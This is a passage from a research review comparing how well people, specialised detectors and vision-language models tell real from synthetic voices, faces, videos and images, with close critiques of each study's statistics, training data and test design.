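The video explanations are more informative because each belongs to a particular clip. Participants mentioned a blending edge, such as a face that looked pasted on, for 16.8% of the manipulated clips and 3.0% of the real ones. They mentioned flicker or glitches for 21.8% and 6.1%, respectively. Both cues therefore help distinguish manipulated clips from real ones. But when participants mentioned a blending edge in a real clip, they judged that clip correctly only 36.1% of the time.

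People mentioned the match between lips and voice almost equally often for real clips (29.0%) and manipulated ones (32.8%). Those who did were right about 86% of the time on both, since a good match can suggest that a clip is real and a bad one that it is fake. Comments about whether the voice sounded natural were less reliable. People who made them were right 88.6% of the time on speech generated from text but only 62.8% of the time on converted voices, which keep the original speaker's rhythm.

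There is little evidence about lighting. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants and implant users discussed the background, including light and shadow, about three times as often as hearing participants, but the researchers reported no accuracy figure for lighting alone.

Music listeners wrote mostly about vocals and lyrics. Comments on vocals, sound and technical quality were distributed differently between right and wrong answers, and Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that these cues helped. They do not list lyrics as a helpful cue. One listener they quote complained that a song's words made no sense, but human lyrics often make little sense either.

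### When other responses reveal a difference

Implicit discrimination means that some measure of a person's response, such as a rating or a brain signal, differs between real and synthetic items even though the person's explicit answers do not. If it exists, people may be registering artefacts without recognising them as signs of synthesis.

Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners also rated each clip on statements such as "The voice sounds mechanical". They rated real clips best, spliced clips lower and fully synthetic clips lowest, with a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between real and fully synthetic speech. The researchers see this as implicit discrimination, but a person who rates a voice as mechanical comes close to saying it is synthetic, and the listeners' marks also separated real from fully synthetic speech to some extent. The ratings and marks most likely differed because listeners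 were willing to criticise a voice on a five-point scale but reluctant to mark most of a clip as fake.

Lavan and colleagues have better evidence, because they collected some ratings before telling anyone that the test included AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, listeners rated voice clones as more dominant than human voices (49.4 against 44.0, p = 0.015). Afterwards, the same listeners could not tell clones from human voices and rated both as about equally real. They apparently heard a difference in manner but did not take it as a sign of synthesis. The effect is small, and the difference in trustworthiness was not significant.

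Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, does not require listeners to give an answer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 30 Mandarin speakers as they judged 297 sentences, a third spoken by humans and the rest generated by a voice cloner, GPT-SoVITS. The participants then heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI" and judged another 297 sentences with new wording. Their judgments were poor before the training and barely improved afterwards.

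The researchers also estimated how the EEG signal followed the changing loudness of the speech. After the training, the responses to human and synthetic speech differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. The researchers found limited differences when they compared the strength of different brain rhythms and when they tried to identify the type of speech from the EEG.

The sentences also differed in how strongly their loudness rose and fell between about 5 and 12 times a second. A brain response that follows loudness could reflect this difference even if the listener had no sense that one voice was artificial. The responses separated after training, which is more interesting, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the training, so simply hearing several hundred more sentences might have had the same effect.

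Moshel, Robinson and colleagues published an older EEG experiment on faces in *Vision Research*, which Dolan (2023) describes in *People frequently perceive AI-generated faces as more authentic than real faces*. A program that analysed brain activity identified generated faces 54% of the time, while people's own answers were right 37% of the time. The answers came from 200 people online and the brain recordings from 22 others, so the comparison is between different groups of people.

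If people's 37% covers equal numbers of real and generated faces, reversing every answer would give 63%, which is better than the program's 54%. People's answers would then have separated real from generated faces better than chance, but with the labels swapped, as with the ChatGPT faces. This would mean people misinterpreted a visible difference, and no hidden signal in the brain would be needed to explain the result.

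In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico found that people recognised generated faces more accurately than real ones in a memory test. This may be because the generated faces were more unusual. Ivory and colleagues' participants rated generated faces as slightly more likely than real ones to stand out in a crowd, though the two studies may not have used similar generators.

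### Feedback and practice

In the largest of these experiments on feedback, *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos from a public collection, half of them fake, and gave the correct answer after each judgement. They then had the same people judge the same videos in a new order. Afterwards, the participants repeated both rounds with 40 videos from a second collection.

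| Collection | Round | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | First | 63.3% | 51.1% | 24.5% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| FakeAVCeleb | Second | 68.0% | 61.2% | 25.2% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| DFDC | First | 59.5% | 46.6% | 27.6% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| DFDC | Second | 68.2% | 61.4% | 25.1% | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The last two columns, d' and c, are calculated from the average rates. They separate, at least roughly, better perception from a greater readiness to answer "fake", although Hashmi and colleagues write that average rates cannot be used to do this. By these measures, viewers told the clips apart better and leaned less towards answering "real".

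However, they were judging clips whose answers they had already seen. Remembering the label for about one clip in eight would explain the whole gain on the first collection, and about one in five would explain it on the second. The experiment may therefore show only that people can remember a few answers, not that they became better at detecting deepfakes. The practice did not obviously carry over to new material either, since participants began the second collection at 59.5%, below their starting score on the first, though the second collection may have been harder.

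After feedback, people corrected 44% of their initial mistakes on the first collection, but they also changed 18% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues used new sentences after training, which is a better test of learning, and found only minimal improvement. Cohen reports in *Is AI voice technology becoming indistinguishable from human speech?* that listeners answered "AI" more often after training. Earlier training with deepfake faces had a similar effect. Practice without lessons also did little for Pavão's participants, who averaged 53.3% in their first session and 53.8% over all sessions, including repeats.

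A short lesson in particular cues did help the undergraduates in the survey by Sun and colleagues. The effect of training may depend on whether people learn what to listen for or only hear labelled examples. None of these experiments compared the two methods directly, and a good test would also use new clips from generators that the participants had not heard in training.

### Confidence

People tend to overestimate how well they detect synthetic media. Hashmi and colleagues asked participants to rate their overall confidence after each of two collections. The ratings averaged 77.6% and 76.7%, about 12 and 13 points above participants' actual accuracy. More confident people were somewhat more accurate on the first collection (a correlation of 0.36), but not reliably so on the second (0.09).

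Ivory and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after every answer. Average confidence was 3.74 for faces and 3.79 for voices, although accuracy was more than 11 points lower for voices. People's confidence in one task accounted for 66% of the differences in their confidence in the other, but the figure for detection ability was only 2%, so people who are good at spotting synthetic faces may not be good at spotting synthetic voices.

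They also measured how well confidence separated a person's right answers from their wrong ones, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The score was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, so by this measure listeners who felt sure were no more likely to be right. In another analysis, people were slightly more confident when they were right about a voice, but only by 0.09 points on the five-point scale, too small a difference for confidence to be a useful guide to whether a voice is real.

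Hearing participants in *What I See is What I Hear* had a much better sense of when they were right than the deaf, hard-of-hearing and implant groups, perhaps because the task was easier for them. They were wrong in 7.4% of their confident answers, compared with 17.7% for the other groups combined. The worst case was deaf participants watching clips in which only the sound was fake, where 68% of their confident answers were wrong, compared with 4% for hearing participants. Captions would show a deaf viewer the forged words without the sound that might reveal the forgery.

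## People and machines tested on the same recordings

Müller and Choong tested people and a detector on the same speech clips at a larger scale than anyone before them. 1,768 people played their online listening game in 2025 and 2026 and gave 35,532 judgements on whether a clip of English speech was real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. The detector combines the speech encoder Wav2Vec 2.0 with the classifier AASIST. People were right 68.7% of the time and the detector 94.5%.

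The game repeats an earlier one from *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Markert and Böttinger, 2021). The earlier game eventually had 472 players and fakes from 13 systems. Players scored 72.8%, and the game's detector scored 95.5%.

In the 2026 game, people found some kinds of fake much harder than others. The table gives the share of fakes that each side caught:

| Type of speech system | People | Detector |
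|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% | above 90% |
| Speech language models, which predict speech piece by piece | 65.9% | 83.7% |
| Older encoder-decoder systems, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | above 90% |
| Flow-matching systems, which turn noise into speech in steps | 76.8% | above 90% |
| Fakes from the ASVspoof 5 contest | 85.9% | above 90% |

The detector's other weakness was diffusion systems, where it scored 84.7%. It scored above 99% on four of the ten types that Müller and Choong distinguish.

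The game shows difficult fakes more often. Under the 2021 formula, a system whose fakes people catch half the time appears nearly seven times as often as one whose fakes they catch 95% of the time. This lowers the human score but cannot explain the detector's lead, because people accepted only 64.1% of the real clips as real. Even if every fake had come from ASVspoof 5, the easiest type in the table, their balanced accuracy would have been 75%.

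### Have listeners become more suspicious?

People's accuracy on fakes fell only slightly between the two games, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the artefacts as well as before but have grown more suspicious of all recordings.

If only suspicion had grown, people would also have caught more fakes, because someone who says "fake" more readily says it about fakes too. The first two rows of this table use the published rates. The third shows what would have happened if the 2021 players had kept the same sensitivity and moved their cut-off until they accepted only 64.1% of real clips:

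| Players | Fakes caught | Real clips accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| 2021, with only the cut-off moved | 80.3% | 64.1% | 1.21 | −0.25 |

The 2026 players caught 71.2% of fakes, well short of 80.3%. They leaned slightly more towards "fake" and separated real from fake speech less well. Poorer separation accounts for roughly five of the 8.6 points they lost on real speech, and the lean accounts for the rest. These d' values use rates pooled over all players, which tends to understate sensitivity when players have different cut-offs, but this affects both years.

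The fakes changed, so people's poorer separation of real from fake recordings does not mean that their hearing or attention got worse. In 2026, 65 of the 138 systems were commercial services or speech language models, and people caught 65.4% of their fakes, compared with 74.9% for the other systems. The steady overall detection rate for fakes therefore combines modern systems with older ones that fool people less often.

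The real clips also changed. In 2021 they came from ASVspoof 2019, and in 2026 from ASVspoof 5, In-the-Wild's clips of public figures, and LJSpeech's recordings of one woman reading aloud. Developers have trained many speech generators on LJSpeech, including several in the game, so players could hear nearly the same voice labelled "fake" in one round and "real" in another. Better fakes can also make people doubt real speech within a single test, as Lavan and colleagues found when clones replaced generic voices.

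Players in 2026 may also have learned from the game itself to lean towards "fake". Each clip was supposed to have an even chance of being real, but the scores of 68.7% overall, 64.1% on real clips and 71.2% on fakes are possible only if about 35% of the clips were real. The breakdown by type of system implies the same share. Only 25 of the first 100 judgements in the public data, Hugging Face's *human perception audio deepfake 2026* (2026), concern real clips. Müller and Choong do not mention this imbalance. The game revealed the right answer after every round, so an attentive player could have noticed that about two in three clips were fake and chosen "fake" more often.

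Players also had more practice in the 2021 game, judging about 32 clips on average, compared with 20 in 2026. Both groups started at about 67% accuracy. In 2021, accuracy rose to 80% after the first ten rounds among people who played at least 20, whereas in 2026 it reached only 71.0% among those who had played more than 15. The 2021 players may have had an easier cue to learn, the silences in ASVspoof 2019, though nobody has tested this.

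The players chose to take part, and the 2021 and 2026 groups may differ. Of the first 200 people in the 2021 game, 158 were in Germany. Older players did worse in 2021 and native English speakers did better, but neither pattern appeared clearly in 2026. The game is anonymous, so some people may have played both versions.

Listeners in other recent experiments did not generally lean towards answering "fake". In *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025), 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese were right 59.11% of the time and, according to Müller and Choong, tended to answer "real". The listeners whom Erscoi and Kinnunen asked to mark synthetic passages were also very reluctant to mark anything.

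The evidence supports only the conclusion that people told real speech from fake less well in the 2026 game than in the 2021 game. People may also have lost trust in recordings generally, but the two games had different fakes, real clips and players, so comparing them cannot show this. Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would be a much better test.

### How far to trust the detector's score

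Müller and Choong describe the detector's accuracy as stable, at 95.5% in 2021 and 94.5% in 2026, but these are different detectors and the first figure is unreliable. The 2021 detector was a small recurrent neural network, which processes sound in sequence, trained on ASVspoof 2019. In the first report on that game, which covered 200 players, it beat people on all but one of the 13 systems. Müller and colleagues later traced its 95% to the silence shortcut. Once they removed the shortcut, people and the detector performed about equally well.

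The game also helped the 2021 detector by resetting its threshold to the equal-error point after 25 rounds, using the correct answers for all the clips played so far. Players received correct answers too, but only for the clips they had heard themselves.

The shortcut probably also explains why the two reports on the 2021 game contradict each other, since a detector that measures silence will fail on different recordings from a listener who attends to the voice. The first report found that people and the detector failed on different speech systems, and that the fakes that fooled the detector most were easy for people. The final report found that people and the detector had the same strengths and weaknesses, a finding that Sun and colleagues repeat in their survey.

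The 2026 detector is a stronger design, but Müller and Choong do not list its training data. Most of the fakes in the game come from MLAAD, a public collection that Müller helped to build. If the laboratory trained the detector on MLAAD, the detector had already trained on fakes from many of the systems in the game, and perhaps on some of the same clips. Müller and Choong acknowledge that detectors usually do worse on generators that were not in their training data.

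The fakes and the real clips also come largely from different collections. File names in the released data indicate that many of the fakes are readings of passages from novels such as *Jane Eyre*, for which the game has no matching human readings. A detector trained on the same collections could have learned to recognize the collection instead of the signs of synthetic speech, though nobody has shown that this happened. The detector's lower scores on speech language models and diffusion systems show that it could not identify every fake this way.

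Müller also has a commercial connection to Resemble AI. The paper lists an affiliation with the company, and Müller's CV describes part-time consulting for it on deepfake detection since 2024. Resemble AI sells synthetic voices, including some used in the game, and its *Detect deepfakes before they cause cybersecurity breaches* advertises software for detecting them. The findings that commercial voices fool people most and that software catches them would suit the company. There is no sign that the connection affected the results. Others can check the accuracy figures because every judgement was released, but they cannot check the detector's training data in the same way.

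### Are people better at recognising real speech?

The best-known evidence in people's favour comes from *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, which Warren, Tucker and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2024. They recruited 1,212 people in the United States, all native English speakers without hearing difficulties, and asked them to wear headphones. Each person heard 20 clips from one of three public collections and said whether each clip was human or computer-generated. The researchers avoided the word "deepfake" in the survey and never told participants the right answers.

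Three people judged each clip, and Warren and colleagues took the majority's answer as the human verdict. They compared it with the average performance of four detectors, which they had retrained separately for each collection:

| Collection | One person, average | Majority of three people | Four detectors, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveFake | 65% | 70% | 74% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 71% | 76% | 78% |
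| FakeAVCeleb | 81% | 86% | 74% |

The paper stresses that people recognised real speech more often than the detectors did. On ASVspoof 2021, the majority accepted 85% of real clips and the detectors 72%, but the detectors caught 84% of the fakes and the majority only 67%. These rates give a d' of 1.51 for people and 1.56 for the detectors, so the two were about equally good at telling real from fake. People leaned towards answering "real" (criterion 0.30) and the detectors towards "fake" (−0.21). People's advantage on real speech therefore came almost entirely from where each side put its cut-off, and raising the detectors' thresholds could have removed it.

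On FakeAVCeleb, by contrast, people did much better than the detectors overall. They judged 97% of the real clips to be real and caught 76% of the fakes, which gives a d' of about 2.6. The real clips are YouTube recordings of celebrities, and all the synthetic speech comes from one older cloning tool, SV2TTS, so the real and fake clips may be easy to tell apart.

The detectors' score of only 74% is harder to explain, since they had trained on other fakes from the same tool. Hashmi and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on FakeAVCeleb videos, compared with 63.3% for people. Those detectors could use the picture as well as the sound, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the 74% is probably due more to the four detectors or their training than to any limit on what software can detect in this speech.

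The real clips in WaveFake's English section are from LJSpeech, the single-voice collection that Müller and Choong used later. Of the three collections Warren and colleagues used, people accepted WaveFake's real clips as real least often, at 77%. Some listeners cited having heard the same voice in earlier clips as a reason for their judgments. This supports the suspicion that LJSpeech lowered people's accuracy on real speech in the 2026 game, regardless of how much they trusted recordings in general.

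Warren and colleagues also report an overall human accuracy of 73%, but they weighted people's scores by the share of fakes in each full collection, and fakes make up 97% of ASVspoof 2021. People scored 76% on the balanced set of clips they heard from that collection, but the weighting lowers this to 68% because they were worse at identifying fakes than real clips.

People and detectors mostly failed on different clips. On ASVspoof 2021, both were wrong on 214 of the 3,400 clips, compared with about 160 expected if their errors were unrelated. Each was therefore only slightly more likely to misclassify a clip that the other misclassified.

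Warren and colleagues grouped about 21,000 usable explanations from participants by theme. When people caught fakes that the detectors missed, they most often mentioned a robotic voice or poor sound quality. Many wrongly believed that a machine could not produce a convincing accent or speech impediment, and many took an audible breath as proof of a human speaker. One participant who trusted accents as a sign of a human speaker began to doubt this after hearing a few more clips.

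### Clips chosen because a detector got them wrong

Two other studies from 2024 seem to favour people more strongly, but in both the researchers chose clips that a detector had misjudged. If a person and a detector each judge 75% of clips correctly and their errors are unrelated, they tie on a random sample. On the clips the detector got wrong, the person still scores 75% and the detector scores 0%. Choosing the clips the person got wrong would reverse the result.

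Han, Mitra and Billah (2024), in *Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio*, tested blind and sighted listeners on recordings from the ASVspoof contests that a detector called ASSERT had misjudged with high confidence. In the larger of their two experiments, 30 blind and 30 sighted people each judged 96 such clips, and both groups were right 59% of the time. The researchers conclude that people outperform the best current models. But ASSERT scored 0% on these clips because they were selected this way, so random guessing would also have outperformed it.

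The overall 59% also understates how well people recognised synthetic speech. Forty of the 96 clips were replays, in which someone plays a genuine recording aloud and records it again. A replay can fool a voice-based security system, but no generator made the speech. On the remaining clips, which were either real or synthetic, both groups were right about 69% of the time:

| Type of clip | Number of clips | Blind listeners | Sighted listeners |
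|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40 | 67% | 65% |
| Text-to-speech | 8 | 91% | 84% |
| Deepfake | 8 | 58% | 71% |
| Replayed | 40 | 44% | 46% |

Blind participants said they compared each clip with the synthetic voice of their screen reader, the software that reads a computer's display aloud. This may be why they did better on text-to-speech clips. Some sighted participants imagined a face saying the words and checked whether its movements seemed plausible. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant, but each is based on only eight clips.

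In interviews for the smaller experiment, three musically trained blind listeners described unusual high-frequency sounds in the deepfake speech. Some people may therefore be able to hear traces in the frequency range that several detectors use. But the researchers did not isolate the sounds, so the listeners may have been describing something else.

Ouajdi, Hadder and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Deepfake Environmental Audio*, tested a detector on everyday sounds such as rain, footsteps and barking dogs. The detector passed each sound through CLAP, a network trained to match sounds with written descriptions, and a small classifier then labelled it real or fake. It was right 98% of the time, but 82% of the collection was fake and the training and test clips came from the same generators, which makes the score less remarkable. It also correctly labelled about 94% of the real sounds.

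Twenty undergraduates then listened to 81 clips that the detector had got wrong. They caught 49% of the 43 fakes it had missed and correctly accepted 71% of the 38 real sounds it had called fake. They could tell real from fake to some extent, because they called only 29% of the real sounds fake, although Ouajdi and colleagues treat 49% as chance performance. Their d' was about 0.5, with a lean towards "real". That lean contributed to the 71%, and mislabelling of a few "real" sounds may also have affected it. The researchers suspected that two recordings of footsteps were studio imitations.

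The students' answers would correct about 60% of the detector's errors, but only if somebody already knew which clips the detector had got wrong. On 1,000 clips, a detector that is 98% accurate makes 20 mistakes, while a listener with the students' average accuracy of 60% would make 400. People would probably do better on the easier clips that the detector gets right, but Ouajdi and colleagues did not test them on any of those.

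### What decides who comes out ahead

Listeners performed about equally well on two collections of ASVspoof speech, scoring 72.8% in the 2021 game and 71% individually in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The detectors' scores varied more, from an average of 78% for the four in Warren and colleagues' experiment to 95.5% with the silence shortcut, so the apparent winner depended much more on the detector than on the listeners.

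The choice of detector matters because detectors differ in design and in their familiarity with the generators in the test. Müller and Choong's detector uses a pretrained encoder, but only one of Warren and colleagues' four does. The other three are older baselines, and an average of all four hides how well the strongest did. Familiarity with the generators helped the detector in the environmental-sound study and may have helped Müller and Choong's.

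Of all these comparisons, Warren and colleagues' test on ASVspoof 2021 came closest to equal terms. They drew the clips at random within the real and fake classes, regardless of which ones people or detectors found difficult. The detectors trained only on the contest's separate training set, so many of the more than 100 speech systems in the test were probably new to them. People and detectors had nearly equal d' on this test, but the human result was the majority judgment of three people, and the average person did worse than the majority. Compared with a single listener, the detectors, though mostly dated, were seven points ahead on ASVspoof 2021 and nine points ahead on WaveFake, but seven points behind on FakeAVCeleb.

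## People and machines tested on the same images and videos

In *Is this real?* (2026), Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Florida report that detection software did better than people on pictures of faces but worse on videos of people talking.

### Still faces and talking faces

In the image test, 2,203 undergraduates each judged 200 faces. Half were photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public collection. The other half were generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN that NVIDIA had trained on the same collection. The researchers removed generated faces with visible faults. Participants had to look at each face for at least three seconds before rating it from 1 (fake) to 10 (real).

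Participants were right 49% of the time. They judged 67% of the photographs and 69% of the generated faces to be real, which gives a d' of about −0.06 and a c of about 0.47. The c value shows a strong lean towards "real". None of the traits the researchers measured, such as analytical thinking, mood and digital skills, predicted who did better.

The paper also reports that people were more confident about real faces than about generated ones. However, its confidence scores come from the same ratings, so a rating of 9 counted as high confidence for a real face and low confidence for a generated one. Anyone who tends to rate faces as real would produce this result, however confident they were.

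Two detectors classified the same kinds of face. A ResNet-50 neural network, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, was right 97% of the time on both real and generated faces. A simpler classifier that used only the frequency content of each picture was right 79% of the time.

In the second study, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) collection, which Hashmi and colleagues also used. Half were real, and half had an altered face but the original sound. About half of the students watched with the sound off. Overall, students correctly identified 75% of the real videos and 50% of the fakes, for an accuracy of 63% and a d' of about 0.67.

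Both video detectors did worse. FaceForensics, which examines the face in individual frames, scored 49%, and a recurrent neural network, which processes frames in sequence, scored 39%. With only 70 videos, random guessing would usually score between 38% and 62%, so both results are consistent with guessing. FaceForensics labeled about 59 of the 70 videos fake, including 30 of the 35 real ones. Moving its threshold would not have helped, because it flagged real videos slightly more often than fakes.

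Students who did better on a short test of analytical thinking also did slightly better on the videos. The paper's figures imply that students with a perfect score would have an area under the curve only about 0.04 higher than students who scored zero. Students with lower positive mood or more experience with technology also did better, but by even less.

### Was it the medium or the detectors?

The researchers attribute people's success on videos to movement and other cues that still pictures lack. In the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, says that videos offer "a richer context". This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the amount of movement. They could have tested the idea by showing some participants the videos and others single frames from them. The still faces and the videos were also forged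 by different methods, and the researchers had removed the most obviously faulty still faces.

The detectors' results depend heavily on their training data. The paper's references indicate that the ResNet-50 detector was trained on pictures from ProGAN, an earlier generator by the NVIDIA team that later built StyleGAN2, so it was tested on images from a generator closely related to one in its training. Neither video detector had trained on DFDC. The researchers deliberately left out detectors that had, such as GenConViT, to avoid testing them on their own training material. This is good practice, but it means that the image detector had a much easier test than the video detectors.

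FaceForensics is also a poor example of software handling movement badly, because it is an image detector that classifies video one frame at a time.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, ran the ResNet-50 detector on 1,200 still pictures from six recent generators, and it caught 1.2% of them. The same published detector had reached 97% accuracy on older still pictures, which shows how much its performance depends on how familiar the pictures are to it.

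Detectors can also do well on video. In the FakeAVCeleb comparison that Hashmi and colleagues cite, detectors scored up to 97.5%, while people did about as well as in the Florida study. Those detectors may also have had an advantage from familiar material. In a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues, people and a detector did about equally well on videos. Detectors' scores ranged from 39% to 97.5% across these tests, so the reversal in the Florida study probably had more to do with the choice of detectors than with video.

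### Nineteen general-purpose models and 1,667 adults

Most detectors in this report are specialised classifiers, whereas vision-language models are general-purpose AI models that accept pictures as well as text and can answer questions about them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 vision-language models on the portraits from an earlier experiment with people.

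In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave 70 photographs from FFHQ to two image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Each generator wrote a description of every photograph, then produced a new portrait from that description. With the originals, this made 210 pictures. Participants found the online test through social media. They practised on four pictures with the right answers shown, then judged 20 more, half of them real, without feedback or a time limit.

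The August 2026 paper recalculated the results for 1,667 adults from the public data. They were right 85.2% of the time on average, but older people did much worse:

| Age | People | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

The criterion was close to zero at every age, so older people were no more trusting or suspicious than younger ones. They were worse at telling real pictures from synthetic ones.

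Accuracy fell by about 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users and 0.23 among computer users, a difference of about 18 and 7 points, respectively, between people 30 years apart in age. Smaller phone screens could hide fine texture, but people chose their own device, so phone users may have differed in other ways. Few older people used a computer. Among phone users in their 60s, women scored 16 points lower than men, while men and women in their 20s to 40s did not differ reliably.

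Kim and Kim suggest that lower confidence explains part of the decline with age. Their statistical model is consistent with this but cannot show whether the lower confidence came first. Participants rated their confidence after judging all the portraits, so people who found the test hard may have felt less confident as a result.

### Better eyesight, worse judgement

Kim and colleagues gave the models the same four practice pictures with the answers, then asked about the remaining 198 pictures one at a time. They tested fourteen models in June 2026, and the best scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their 20s and 30s. They tested five newer models in July, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%.

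Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 synthetic portraits but also called 15 of the 66 real photographs (22.7%) synthetic, which shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a judge can perceive. The table compares it with people and three other models. The d' and c values for all adults, and the d' values for the last two models, are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Synthetic caught | Real called synthetic | Balanced accuracy | d' | c |
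|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% | 3.13 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| Adults of all ages | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% | 1.11 | 1.45 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest d' of any judge, but its balanced accuracy only matched that of people in their 20s because it answered "synthetic" too readily. With the same d' and no bias toward either answer, it would have scored about 96%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias and judged almost everything to be real. It scored 7.6 points below people in their 60s, although its d' was no lower than theirs.

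The model's exact d' of 3.41 is uncertain because it depends on the correction for a perfect hit rate. If the model had missed one synthetic portrait, its d' would have been about 3.0, still well above the 2.33 of people in their 20s.

The models' bias toward one answer also depended on the example pictures they were shown. Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different examples, and Claude Fable 5 scored higher than in the first test every time, averaging 91.9%. It had already caught every synthetic portrait, so the improvement must have come from accepting more real photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1%, but scored only 84.5% with one set of examples. Across all 19 models, about a quarter of the pictures received a different answer at least once in the six runs. Some of this variation was random, since two of the four models that repeated the identical test changed about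 a tenth of their answers.

The paper concludes that people still have the better "calibration", meaning a criterion near zero, or little bias toward either answer. That is true of these answers, but bias is usually easier to correct than poor sensitivity. Bias matters more on a website where most pictures are real than in a test where half are synthetic. If 1% of a website's pictures were synthetic, Claude Fable 5 would wrongly flag about 22 photographs for every fake it caught.

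Some of the portraits may also have been in the models' training data, which could have given the models an advantage. FFHQ is public, and the portraits had been on the test's website since August 2025.

### Why people did so well on these portraits

The students in Florida scored 49%, while people in their 20s, the youngest group in this experiment, scored 88.5%. The two groups were about the same age, and both experiments took their real photographs from FFHQ, so most of the difference probably comes from the synthetic faces and the way the tests worked.

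ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 are general-purpose generators, while StyleGAN2 was built to produce faces from this collection. In the portrait test, 69% of participants said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, and 65% mentioned the texture of skin or fabric. A fault in the form inflated both figures by about five percentage points. Amy Dawel of the Australian National University says in the university's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that faces from tools such as ChatGPT do not show how realistic the most advanced face generators have become.

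Results depend on more than the choice of generator, because the faces can also vary greatly with the prompt and with which images a researcher keeps. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only 20% of ChatGPT faces as synthetic. Pavão kept Midjourney's most convincing pictures, and people got 53.8% right. Kim and Kim generated one portrait per photograph with each generator, without picking the most deceptive ones.

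The test conditions may also have helped. Participants saw the right answers for four practice pictures, two of them synthetic, which may have shown them what skin and lighting looked like in the generators' pictures. They each judged only 20 portraits, for fun, while the Florida students judged 200 for course credit.

Easier fakes could also explain why people judged 85.7% of the real photographs here to be real, but only 67% in the Florida study. The same thing happened with voices in Lavan and colleagues' tests.

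Kim and Kim say people may be learning to recognise synthetic pictures as they see more of them, but acknowledge that their data cannot test this. Testing it would require showing the same pictures to comparable groups in different years.

### Pictures after sharing, printing and rephotographing

The portraits were clean files, but pictures in circulation have often passed through several apps, and some are photographs of a screen or a printed page. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, built RRDataset to test how this affects detection. They started with 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic pictures, including news scenes such as wars and disasters. They sent every picture through platforms such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook two to six times, and made "re-digitised" copies by scanning prints or photographing prints, screens and projections.

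Seventeen detectors and ten vision-language models judged the pictures. The researchers also tested 192 people in a quiet room with a high-resolution display. Participants judged 120 pictures, looked at a few labelled examples of each type and then took the test again. Half of the human test, roughly, used everyday scenes and the rest used news-like scenes. These are balanced accuracies calculated from the published results, with the two groups of people averaged:

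| Judge | Original | Shared online | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT, the best detector overall | 94.5% | 94.0% | 80.3% |
| DIRE | 94.0% | 94.1% | 50.2% |
| SAFE | 93.3% | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| AIDE | 78.9% | 76.7% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 84.7% | 73.1% |
| People, before the examples | 69.2% | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| People, after the examples | 72.5% | 67.1% | 67.0% |

The detectors that failed labelled nearly every picture as real. After online sharing, SAFE caught fewer than 1% of the synthetic pictures while accepting 99% of the real ones. DIRE stayed as accurate after online sharing but caught only 1.4% of synthetic pictures after re-digitisation. Fine pixel patterns are unlikely to survive printing and photographing, so a detector that relies on them has little left to measure. AIDE's results hardly changed; it also uses the content of the picture.

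People lost about 14 points from both kinds of damage. They still did better than the detectors whose performance had collapsed, but DRCT beat people on every type of picture. The comparison favours the detectors somewhat, because nearly all of them had trained further on part of RRDataset. GPT-4o beat people throughout without receiving any examples from RRDataset.

Across all the pictures, people averaged about 60% before the examples and 69% afterwards, which was also the average for the 17 detectors. The improvement looks real, because people caught more synthetic pictures without rejecting more real ones overall. It is less clear that the examples caused it, because everyone had just judged 120 pictures, no comparison group skipped the examples, and the second test may have reused pictures from the first.

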